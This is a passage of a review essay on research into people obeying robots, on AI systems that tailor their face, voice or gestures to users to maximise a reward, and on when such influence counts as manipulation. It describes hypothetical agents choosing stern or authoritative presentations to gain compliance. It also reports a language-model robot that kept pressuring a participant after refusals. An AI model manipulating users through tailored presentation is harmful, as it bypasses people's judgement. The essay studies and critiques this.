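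When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ended if the teacher still refused. Milgram counted a man as obedient only if he pressed all 30 switches, and 26 of the 40 did (65%). Psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% would. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of laughter.

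Milgram ran many other versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 of them, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to 450 volts. The rate varied widely with the set-up. Nine of 40 participants went to 450 volts when the experimenter left the room and told them to carry on alone, and one of 40 did when participants could choose the level of shock. Tape recordings show that the procedure was less uniform than Milgram's description suggests, because the experimenter often went beyond the four prods. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the set-up was real.

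### Milder versions

Researchers can no longer run Milgram's full procedure because of the distress it caused. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater et al., 2006) replaced the learner with a virtual character. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) had pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real but mildly painful shocks, which removes the need for a cover story.

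Researchers can also stop the procedure early. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, they may repeat it if the supposed shocks stop at the tenth switch, 150 volts, and they look after participants afterwards. But few people refuse by that point. All 40 men in Milgram's 1963 experiment went well past 150 volts, and in Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches for a human experimenter.

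Several robot studies use a tedious task instead of shocks. Participants work until they want to quit, and the authority then urges them to go on. This is much safer, but it removes most of the moral conflict, because participants who continue are wasting their own time rather than hurting someone else.

### Renaming files for a robot

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) asked people to change file extensions from .jpg to .png, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could stop at any time. Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four prods modelled on those in Milgram's obedience experiments, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The task ended when a participant still refused after the fourth prod, or otherwise after 80 minutes.

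Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The others had Jim, a Nao robot with a childlike voice, which sat on a desk and gestured as it spoke. A hidden operator controlled the robot. To explain the delays while the operator chose a reply, the researchers told participants that Jim needed "thinking time", which it signalled with a blinking light on its chest.

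In one experiment, 86% of participants kept renaming files to the end when a human experimenter was in charge, compared with 46% when a robot was. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, reports that people argued with the robot and offered it compromises, but that many then carried on with the task. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

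A harmless-looking robot can therefore get many people to continue with something they want to stop, but it is less clear whose authority they were obeying. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person. Participants could easily have done so, because they had heard that the researchers were testing the robot for the engineering department.

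An experiment with only one robot can't show whether the robot's body affected obedience. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports a later series of experiments that compared robots with different bodies, and a robot that participants knew was remotely controlled. About half of the participants again continued after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether it seemed autonomous. They suggest that obedience may depend more on how much authority people think the robot has. However, people who have just spent an hour obeying a robot may credit it with authority to justify what they did, so a correlation between obedience and perceived authority would not show which came first.

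Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the task with Pepper and found a smaller gap: 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. People also worked more slowly for Pepper. They took an average of 82 seconds per file and renamed 224 files, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files under the human, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. These figures are hard to reconcile, because if everyone had worked for equally long, the slower group would have renamed only about a quarter as many files. A few people with very long pauses may have raised the average time. Counting only who stayed to the end would have missed much of the difference between the robot and the human, because some people seem to have obeyed the robot without trying very hard.

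Pepper is larger than the Nao and came closer to matching the human experimenter, but this is poor evidence that a robot's size makes people more likely to obey it, because the two experiments took place in different countries and obedience to the human also differed between them.

### A coach that asks for more practice

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of robots' bodies more directly. Participants learned to find hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, with feedback from a coach called Alex. They were told to practise until they felt ready for a test, but there was no test. The first four times they asked to move on, Alex urged them to keep practising, in stronger terms each time, up to "it is absolutely essential that you continue with practice". The fifth request ended the session. The researchers measured how long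 people kept going between their first and fifth requests, after a made-up score had told them that they were good enough to pass.

Alex was a woman, a Nao robot, or a Roomba with a printed shell and a webcam on top. Both robots ran without a hidden operator and used the same script and synthetic voice, so comparing them comes close to changing only the body. The woman also kept to the script and did not answer unexpected questions.

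Sixty civilians took part in the first experiment, half with the coach in the room and half with the coach on live video. The researchers then wondered whether both robots were too small and cute to command obedience. For a second experiment, with 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, they added Baxter, a mechanical-looking humanoid about six feet tall. They also thought that cadets, who learn to follow orders, might be more obedient than civilians.

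| Coach | Human-likeness score (0 to 100) | Extra practice by civilians (seconds) | Extra practice by cadets (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 1,292 | 1,656 |
| Nao | 45.9 | 574 | 527 |
| Modified Roomba | 0.4 | 588 | 685 |
| Baxter | 27.3 | not tested | 469 |

People practised for more than twice as long for the human as for any robot. Practice times did not differ significantly between the robots, and the averages did not track the robots' human-likeness or size. Cadets practised longest for the converted vacuum cleaner and least for Baxter. Height therefore did not seem to increase obedience, just as it did not increase voluntary help in Faber and colleagues' experiment with the service table. Cadets were no more obedient to robots than civilians were, although the researchers did not formally test this difference.

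The experiments can't show that the robots were equally effective, because each robot coached only 21 to 27 cadets. The average difference between the Roomba and Baxter was more than three and a half minutes, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to more than seven minutes. Haring and colleagues can rule out a difference between the robots as large as the one between robots and people, but not a moderate one.

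The gap between human and robot coaches also has more than one possible explanation. The cadets' human coach was in her fourth year and most of them were in their first, so she probably outranked them. But rank can't explain the result for civilians, whose coach was one of the researchers. Some participants complained that the coach's feedback didn't help them learn, and Haring and colleagues suspect that people forgive unhelpful feedback more readily from a person than from a machine.

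The coach's physical presence may have mattered more than its appearance. Civilians practised for an average of 936 seconds when the coach was in the room and 700 seconds when it was on a screen. This difference was not quite significant (p = 0.054), but became significant once the researchers accounted for how long each person had practised before asking to stop (p = 0.047). The result is consistent with the earlier finding that people carried out odd requests more often for a robot in the same room.

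No group practised without a coach, so it is hard to say how much of the extra time was due to obedience. Some people might have kept going for several minutes if an on-screen message had advised it. The researchers also excluded seven civilians who did not finish within the hour, and these may have been among the most obedient.

### Giving shocks on a robot's orders

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) used the 150-volt version of Milgram's procedure. Twenty people took orders from a humanoid robot and another 20 from a professor. In each group, 18 (90%) pressed all ten shock switches. The two who defied the robot stopped at the eighth switch, and the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

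The researchers believe this was the first experiment to show that people will hurt another person because a robot tells them to. Grzyb and Dolinski later found the same 90% obedience to a human experimenter, so the professor's group was not unusually obedient.

This result is weaker evidence that a robot has as much authority as a professor. When almost everyone obeys, one authority has little room to do better than another. With 20 people in each group, the true obedience rates could also differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. A difference between robot and human might have appeared at higher voltages, where most of Milgram's defiant participants stopped, but researchers can't ethically go that far.

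### The same robot as an authority and as a peer

If a robot's role matters more than its appearance, giving the same robot a different role should change how people respond. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, tested this by giving the robot Pepper two roles. Participants answered difficult memory and attention questions, heard Pepper's suggestion and could then change their answer. Half of them dealt only with Pepper, which acted as the experimenter. For the others, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper.

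Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the experimenter. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on studies of people. In Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, Saunderson puts the helper's success at around 60% with both men and women. As the experimenter, Pepper persuaded around 45% of women and 25% of men. The study had only 32 participants, so each of the last two figures probably comes from about eight people. Pepper was also more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it threatened to take money away for wrong ones.

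Saunderson suggests that people did not see the robot as a legitimate authority, or that some men felt it threatened their independence. But the helper had a human researcher in the room to vouch for it, while the robot experimenter was on its own, so the helper's advantage could have come from either Pepper's role or the researcher's presence. The experiment also measured whether people took advice on a puzzle, which is closer to reliance than to obedience.

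A 2018 field experiment tested whether people would obey a robot that no researcher had introduced. On two Sunday afternoons, a PR2, a large two-armed robot, stood in front of an exit of a public building. It told people in a low-pitched voice that the exit was closed and directed them to another 30 metres away. When the robot only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people obeyed (78%). When it had no sign but spread its arms and raised its torso as people approached, 29 of 48 obeyed (60%).

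People rated the moving robot as more aggressive, but its gestures did not make them more obedient. The gestures may even have reduced obedience, although the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.08) or to the missing sign. The experiment suggests that a robot can direct strangers without a visible human behind it. However, obeying was easy because the detour was short, and the robot stood in front of the button that opened the door.

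### A robot that objects to an order

Robots can also resist people's orders. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues had 27 students command a robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. Just before the task, the students saw another robot finish building the red tower and say it was proud of it. When told to knock that tower down, the first robot protested that the other robot had "worked really hard on it". If the student insisted, it said "Please, no!" and made sobbing noises.

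The protesting robot was either a Nao or an iRobot Create, a wheeled machine that the researchers had modified to be about the Nao's size. The red tower fell in 9 of 13 sessions with the Nao and 11 of 14 with the Create, which was not a significant difference. The researchers take this as evidence that what a robot does matters more than how it looks. But with so few participants, the experiment might not have detected a difference even if the Nao was more persuasive by 30 percentage points or more. Briggs and Scheutz's *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* describes an earlier experiment, which showed that a robot's protest and distress could dissuade some people from finishing the task.

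Students who spared the red tower agreed much less that the robot was supposed to knock it down (3.9 on a nine-point scale, against 7.7 for those who went ahead). They did not see the robot as more humanlike. This fits the idea that students' understanding of the rules guided them more than their view of the robot, though they gave these ratings after choosing.

### Following a faulty robot out of a fire

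*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports a mock emergency in which people followed a robot. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, and a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led them to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

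While the volunteers completed a survey, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot, now lit up and with white arms for pointing, directed people to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by. The volunteers followed it, even though they had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

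The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the situation seems to have mattered a great deal. But people following a guide out of a fire are trying to save themselves and may have thought the robot knew of a better exit, so this is not obedience in Milgram's sense. Some may also have guessed that the smoke was part of the experiment and followed the robot because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

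All the volunteers saw the same kind of robot, so this experiment can't show whether its appearance mattered. In Weerawardhana and colleagues' fire scene, the TIAGo did better than the Turtlebot, but only on video. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot instead of the crowd when it explained its directions.

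### Do role and situation matter more than appearance?

These experiments lend some support to the view that people obey a robot because of its role and the situation, and that its appearance adds little. Geiskkovitch, Haring, Briggs and their colleagues each compared robots with very different bodies and found no significant difference in obedience, but changes in the situation sometimes had large effects. Milgram found a similar pattern with human experimenters. When different actors played the experimenter and the learner, 20 of 40 people obeyed instead of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Obedience fell much further when the experimenter left the room.

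Haslam and colleagues found that moving Milgram's experiment from Yale to a dingy office in an industrial area made no significant difference. When another volunteer took over the experimenter's job, 11 of 20 people still went to 450 volts. Prestige and formal status therefore seem to matter less than textbooks suggest. Explicit orders and the experimenter's presence in the room mattered more. This could help explain why making the robot Pepper the experimenter did not make it more persuasive, since it still only offered suggestions.

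Researchers have tested how appearance affects obedience with only a handful of robot designs, in groups too small to rule out moderate differences. Haring and colleagues gave every robot the same voice, so they did not test whether an authoritative voice would increase obedience. None of their robots looked fully human, and the researchers suggest that an android such as Geminoid might command as much obedience as a person.

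That suggestion matters because people obeyed humans more than robots in all the tedious tasks. If they did so because humans look human, appearance has a large effect, but only near the top of the human-likeness scale. People may instead obey a human because a human can be disappointed in them, remember their refusal or get them into trouble. In that case, they would obey an android they knew to be a machine no more than they would a Nao.

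A robot's authority is also hard to separate from that of the people who put it there. In nearly all of these experiments, a human researcher recruited the participants, introduced the robot or assigned its job. Even the people who met the robot at the exit could reasonably assume that the building's managers wanted it there. If people were obeying the researchers rather than the robot, changing the robot's body would make little difference, even if its appearance might affect its own authority.

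In an experiment with 106 people, the experimenter told each participant to switch off a robot after working with it, and the robot then asked them not to. A third left it on. Some people will therefore side with a robot against a human authority, although most participants did not, and the robot was making a plea rather than giving an order.

Even if role matters most, people often learn a machine's role from its appearance. Milgram's experimenter wore a technician's coat, Cormier and colleagues' actor wore a lab coat, and the evacuation robot had its job written on its side. None of these studies compared the same robot with and without a uniform or label. A uniform or label might well influence obedience more than height or a human-like face does, and it would be much cheaper to change.

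## AI systems that choose or optimize their own presentation

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a researcher chose the machine's body, face or voice, and everyone in a group met the same version. A company whose AI appears on a screen can give every user a different face, and can change it halfway through a conversation. In adaptive presentation, the system makes such changes by itself, for a particular user or in response to results. This could make appearance more influential than the earlier experiments suggest, because a feature that attracts some people and repels others has little effect on average, but an adaptive system could show it only to the people it attracts.

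### Who or what makes the choice

In the simplest arrangement, a designer fixes one presentation for everybody, as with the Nao robot. Many products instead let users choose, as ChatGPT does with its preset voices. *Meta's Muse gains voice and avatars in the US* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November 2026, Meta's assistant, Muse, gained hundreds of voices in the US and an avatar that reacts during the conversation.

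A developer can also write a rule that tailors the presentation to the user. For example, a navigation app might switch to a French voice when the phone's language is French. *AffAdapt* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, a prototype character that talks aloud with people about sensitive subjects. The character's emotional state shifts with how the user communicates, and its face, posture and gestures change to match, though its expression sometimes doesn't fit its words.

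A system can also show people different versions of itself and keep whichever works best. Online advertisers already do this with words and pictures. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language model that Facebook trained on the performance of its adverts, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, reports that Meta has since released more tools for making and testing adverts. There is no good public evidence that any company trains the face or voice of a conversational assistant in the same way. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, warns that advertisers could in future build avatars that adapt their gender, hair, clothes, voice and accent to each user.

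An AI agent could change its own presentation to help it complete a task. An agent collecting overdue payments, for example, might generate an older face and a stern voice without being told to consider its appearance. Current systems can adjust parts of their presentation. Speech models vary their tone as they talk, and a language model can choose a robot's gestures. An agent with access to image and voice generators could in principle redesign itself completely, but no published study seems to have documented an agent doing so on its own initiative.

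### Maximizing a reward

A system that tailors its presentation and learns from results is trying to solve this problem:

a(x) = argmaxₐ E[R | x, a]

Here x stands for the system's data about the user, such as age, location and past behaviour, and a is a presentation. R is the reward, a number that measures success. E[R | x, a] is the expected reward, which is the average reward when the system shows presentation a to users with features x, and argmax selects the presentation with the highest expected reward. If R is 1 when a user agrees to a request and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of agreement.

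*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines its task in almost the same way, except that x describes the product, the system chooses a text, and the reward is the share of viewers who click. In the other arrangements, a designer who fixes one presentation ignores x, and a written rule uses x without measuring R. For an AI agent, a is part of a larger choice that includes what to say and when.

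A system starts without these averages and has to estimate them by trial and error. Rosenberg compares the process to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and adjusts the heating until the room reaches the target. A system can likewise try to influence a user, detect the reaction, adjust its tactics and repeat. Rosenberg also points out that a platform could keep learning about one person through many different characters. It would have a record of every earlier encounter, even though the user would think each character was a stranger.

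Nothing in the formula requires the user to benefit. That depends on R:

- If R is sales, the system will favour the face that sells the most, including to people who later regret buying, unless the developer subtracts returns and complaints.
- If R is time spent, it will favour a voice that people find hard to stop talking to, even if they would rather have had a quick answer.
- If R is compliance, it will favour whatever gets people to say yes. In the Mandarin voice experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an authoritative voice made people far more likely to accept false information, so a system with this reward would learn to use that voice whether or not the information was true.
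- If R is progress towards the user's own goal, tailoring could help the user.

Health coaching is a natural use for the last of these. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots that encouraged behaviors such as exercising, eating better and taking medication. But success is hard to measure, because changing a habit takes a long time and people often relapse. A system that scored each exercise session separately might settle on a stern coach because it got the user to do ten more squats that day, even if the user then avoided it the following week.

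Rewards that sound alike can favour different designs. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people used an AI assistant that argued against experts' recommendations, with wording that varied in warmth and in how closely it was tailored to them. The cues that changed how persuasive the assistant was did not detectably change how much people relied on it. A developer who rewarded a system for changing opinions might therefore end up with different cues from one who rewarded it for changing decisions. Similarly, *Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026) reports that early work on advertising images tried to make them more attractive, but this rarely led to more clicks.

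Training that rewards an AI agent only for finishing tasks will also reinforce any change of face or voice that helps it finish them, even if the developers never considered appearance.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose half of an assistant's users accept its recommendation when it has no face. The developer tries two faces, and two equally large groups of users react to them in opposite ways.

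| | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No face | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Face A | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Face B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Each group's better face | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An ordinary experiment that showed each face to a random half of the users would find 50% agreement with both, so the face would seem not to matter. But a system that always matched users with the face that persuades them more would get 60% agreement. If it matched only 80% of users correctly, and the rest agreed 40% of the time, agreement would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. With a million users, that is 60,000 more people agreeing than if everyone saw the same face. Even a system that was right 55% of the time would gain one percentage point, or 10,000 people.

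A researcher could find the effect by analysing the groups separately, but would have to know which feature divides them. A company that records many features of its users can search for such a feature.

But tailoring gains nothing if the same presentation is best for everyone, and the gain can be small even when it isn't. In the museum experiment where a robot asked for donations, men gave more on average to the female robot, and women gave only slightly more to the male one. Giving each visitor the robot that their gender gave more to would have raised the average donation by only about six cents, compared with giving everyone the female robot.

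The effect in the example is also larger than the average effect of a human-like appearance on trust. A 60% to 40% split within each group corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, compared with an average of about 0.12. Effects within particular groups could be larger than that average, but studies would have to show this for each feature.

### What an online shop learned from clicks

The best evidence on learned tailoring comes from product images. *One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed with the Chinese online retailer JD.com that generates different advertising images for different groups of shoppers. The researchers collected three weeks of records on 40 million users, including their age, purchasing power, sensitivity to promotions and which adverts they clicked.

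For each product, the system sorted users into at most five groups with similar tastes. The groups varied by product. Men and women preferred different smartphone images, for example, while preferences for shoe images differed mainly by age. The researchers then trained one model to predict which of two images a given group would click more often, and used its predictions to train a second model that designs the images.

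In a week-long test on 10,000 popular products, shoppers clicked on 1.54% of the tailored images, compared with 1.46% of those from a version of the system that had not been trained on clicks, a relative increase of 5.5%. The best untailored competitor, from *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), reached 1.51%, an increase of 3.4%, so more than half of the improvement was possible without tailoring. Another competitor did slightly worse than the version not trained on clicks, even though it was also designed to increase them.

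Tailoring added about three clicks per 10,000 views over the best competitor, a gain too small to detect in a laboratory experiment. The researchers give no margin of error, but they point out that even tiny improvements can be worth a lot of money to a large shop. The system achieved this gain even though it was poor at predicting what people would like. Given one view that led to a click and one that didn't, its model of users' preferences correctly identified the first about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that real matching is much less accurate than the 80% in the hypothetical example, although the two figures measure different things.

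The experiment shows that a company can tailor presentation to millions of people and profit from it. It can't show how much a tailored face or voice would influence them, because clicking on a picture of a shoe is very different from trusting a face.

### Faces blended with the viewer's own

Researchers have tested faces tailored to the viewer, but they tailored them by written rules and mostly used photographs of people. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) used morphing software to blend politicians' faces with those of more than 1,000 American voters, subtly enough that the voters did not notice. From three studies, they concluded that people base their votes partly on how much a candidate looks like them, even in high-profile elections. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them?* names George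 W. Bush, John Kerry and Hillary Clinton among the politicians, and argues that the findings also show how little a candidate's appearance can do to change an election.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012) note in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* that only one such experiment with voters found an overall preference for the blended face. The others found effects that depended on additional factors and did not replicate reliably.

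In their own test, Giang and colleagues photographed students and blended each one's eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth into strangers' faces, using 40% of the student's face and 60% of the stranger's. Other people judged each student and the matching blend to be more closely related than real parents and children. A week later, the students played a game in which they could invest money with partners who had these faces and either cooperated or cheated.

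Among the 58 students in the analysis, a face's resemblance to their own did not affect how much they invested, how much they liked the face or whether they expected its owner to cooperate. The only difference was that they remembered faces resembling their own better. Earlier use of the same game had shown an effect of smiling, so the game could be used to detect at least some effects of faces.

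The most reliable positive results come from a different method, in which people have to choose the most trustworthy of several faces that are identical except for the blending. A slight resemblance can determine which face they choose when they have no other information. Effects in the experiments on robots' faces were also clearest when people had little other information. So Rosenberg, who warns that avatars could borrow a user's features to gain trust, probably presents the effect as more dependable than it is.

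Researchers have hardly tested the idea with AI avatars, though these are now easy to make. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) gave people AI-generated avatars and voices modelled on themselves and asked how strongly they identified with these. Openly using a person's likeness to encourage them is quite different from secretly blending it into a salesperson's face.

### Agents that copy people's movements

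People often imitate the posture and gestures of someone they are talking to, and some studies suggest that this makes them more likeable. *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether imitation also helps an artificial agent. People in virtual reality listened to an agent present an argument while it either repeated their own head movements four seconds later or used movements recorded from another participant. The copying agent was more persuasive and made a better impression, although people couldn't tell that it was copying them.

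In *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), participants had to work out which of two partners was human. When the computer copied their movements, participants did worse than chance because they tended to mistake it for the human.

*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) found little evidence that an avatar gains rapport or trust by copying people's movements. In the first study, people and avatars took turns describing photographs, and people felt slightly more rapport with an avatar that copied their head and upper body movements. In a second study of 54 people, with a single analysis chosen in advance, copying had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust, though trust ratings differed in the expected direction (p = 0.06). In a virtual maze, people followed an avatar's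 advice about 63% of the time whether or not it had copied them. Hale and Hamilton suspect that their first result was a false positive.

Hale and Hamilton also describe mixed results from other researchers. In one study, copying increased liking and trust when one avatar did it but not when another did. These results don't directly refute the 2005 finding about persuasion, because Hale and Hamilton's avatars gave advice in a maze and did not argue for anything. But they suggest that copying does not reliably win people over.

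The details of the copying rule can also matter. When one person moves their right hand, a partner can mirror them by moving the left hand or copy them anatomically by moving the right. *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect* compared the two using a virtual human that copied people's head movements after two seconds. Mirroring made people feel more positive about the virtual human, while anatomical copying had the opposite effect. Timing affects whether people notice the copying. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, about 30% of people detected it with a one-second delay and about 4% with a three-second delay.

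Software can also show each person in a conversation a different version of the same speaker, which no human speaker can do face to face. In *Transformed social interaction augmented gaze and social influence*, Bailenson, Beall and colleagues altered a speaker's head movements in a virtual room so that each of two listeners saw the speaker looking only at them. Women, but not men, agreed more with the speaker's message in this condition than in the others. Because the effect appeared only among women, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

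### When users choose for themselves

Tailoring that users don't notice may also work less well than giving them a choice. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 Americans chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some saw no avatar, some picked one from a gallery, and the rest described one for an AI to draw. The chatbot either kept one writing style or adjusted its style after each message to match the user's.

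People who had created an avatar felt more rapport with the chatbot. The kind of avatar explained only about 4% of the differences in rapport. The researchers also tested six outcomes, which makes it more likely that this result (p = 0.013) arose by chance. The adaptive writing style followed users' style more closely over time, but people were less satisfied with it (d = 0.35) and thought it was less adaptive. Brandt and Wang suggest this was because frequent changes of style made the chatbot seem incoherent.

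The system in this experiment adapted its wording, and a face that kept changing might seem even stranger. A system could avoid the problem by choosing a presentation once and keeping it. But simple matching rules can fail. When Ghazali and colleagues matched a robot's gender to the participant's, trust did not increase. A learning system could at least abandon a rule that didn't work.

### A language-model robot in a jacket and glasses

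*Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025), a small pilot study, comes closest to testing an AI that chooses its own presentation. The researchers connected the robot Pepper to a language model, which wrote everything the robot said and chose gestures to go with it, such as a bow or a wink, but they chose the robot's clothes themselves.

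Twelve people each divided 100 Swiss francs between fictional charities, 20 school lessons between subjects, and 400 grams of food between ingredients. After each decision, the robot Pepper argued for whichever option had received the least. People changed their allocation as it suggested in 22 of 36 cases (61%).

This figure is less striking than it sounds because Pepper's requests were modest. The robot typically asked people to move 10 of the 100 francs or one or two of the 20 lessons. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its decisions without hearing from the robot, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but told the researchers that it wasn't persuasive at all.

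The robot Pepper wore no clothes for four of the participants and a dark jacket and glasses for the other eight. For four of those eight, the language model's prompt also described the outfit and included an instruction to act as a professional adviser.

| Condition | Suggestions followed | Average increase in the recommended option | Rated persuasiveness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clothes | 6 of 12 | 46% | 4.67 |
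| Clothes | 7 of 12 | 22% | 4.17 |
| Clothes, and the model knew about them | 9 of 12 | 37% | 5.17 |

People most often followed the robot that was dressed and knew it was dressed, but they moved the most resources for the undressed one, perhaps because of two extreme responses. With four people per condition, one unusually agreeable person could account for any of these differences, and the researchers draw no conclusion about the effect of clothes.

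A larger study with the same design would still have trouble isolating the effect of appearance, because the third condition can change the conversation as well as the clothes. A model given information about its jacket and adviser role may use different words. Participants in that condition also asked more follow-up questions (19, compared with 7 and 6), which gave Pepper more chances to persuade them.

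The model's behaviour also varied when its instructions stayed the same. It kept pressing one person after two clear refusals but gave up on two others, although it had been instructed to persist. An experiment on an AI that chooses its own presentation would have to let the model pick the jacket, record whether it dressed differently for different people, and compare its choices with randomly assigned outfits.

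## When influence through appearance is manipulation

In that pilot study, the researchers dressed the robot Pepper themselves. Suppose instead that a system put on glasses because its records showed that people agreed more often with a robot in glasses. Some people would call this manipulation, while others would see little difference between this and dressing up for a job interview.

### Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation

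Experimenters often call anything that changes people's minds "persuasive". Philosophers draw finer distinctions, and an avatar that sells savings accounts for a bank can illustrate them:

- Persuasion, in the strict sense, gives people reasons that they can assess. The avatar shows the account's interest rate next to the rates at other banks.
- A nudge is a subtle change in how people encounter a choice, which aims to help them choose better and leaves every option open. The avatar presents the account with the highest rate first.
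- Deception creates a false impression. The avatar wears a badge that says "independent adviser", although it recommends only the bank's own accounts.
- Manipulation gets round people's judgement instead of informing it. The avatar looks hurt when a customer hesitates, and the customer signs up out of guilt.

Nudging and manipulation overlap. Patients seem more willing to have an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who exploits this is nudging patients or manipulating them.

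Definitions of manipulation differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), one influential definition, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers a voice that gets slightly firmer when presenting the most profitable option, but not a guilt trip, which people usually notice.

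Other philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into holding a false belief, feeling an unsuitable emotion or accepting a bad reason. The avatar's hurt look would count, because the customer has done nothing to feel guilty about. But nagging also seems manipulative, and it doesn't have to mislead anyone.

Other accounts of manipulation emphasize pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from medical ethics, a patient takes a drug because they feel intimidated and the doctor will be upset if they don't. A large robot with a stern voice might exert the same pressure without hiding anything.

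Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions, so they are hard to apply to software that found an effective face by trial and error. Michael Klenk's definition is more useful here. He argues that manipulators disregard whether their method shows the other person any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A developer who rewarded a system for sales and never checked how it made those sales would fit this description, even if nobody had planned the system's face.

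### An argument for constraints

The case for constraining systems that choose their own presentation rests on four claims:

1. Presentation changes what people do without giving them a reason to do it.
2. Such influence is wrong when the person would reject it on learning of it.
3. A system rewarded for compliance will find influence of this kind.
4. Telling people that they face a machine does not remove the influence.

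If all four claims are true, good intentions and an on-screen notice are not enough, and something else has to limit how a system may use its face and voice. But each claim needs some qualification.

### Does appearance give people a reason?

When Ghazali and colleagues gave a robot upturned eyebrows and lips, people paid for its help more often, although its advice was no better and its face gave them no reason to pay.

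Appearance can also be useful information. A steward's orange vest is a good reason to follow their directions, and a hesitant voice may show that a speaker is unsure. People who rely on such cues are using their judgement.

A developer can give the same vest, face or voice to a good system or a bad one. A confident voice would be informative if systems used it only when they were likely to be right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, an authoritative voice more than tripled people's acceptance of false information, so their trust in that voice was misplaced.

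The claim also holds for only some presentations. On average, a human-like appearance has little effect on trust, and Haring and colleagues found no significant difference in obedience to three very different robots. In the experiments, particular faces and voices sometimes changed what people did, mostly when people had little other information.

### No appearance is neutral

Influencing someone without giving a reason isn't always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be odd to call dressing up for a date or an interview manipulation, even though it shows little about what the person is like on other days. Doctors wear white coats and salespeople wear suits. A machine has to look like something, and any look may influence somebody, so a critic could ask why machines should meet a stricter standard than people.

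A company has to give its avatar some face, but this doesn't entitle it to pick the one that best weakens customers' resistance. The encyclopedia responds to a similar defence of nudges, that some influence is unavoidable, with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview.

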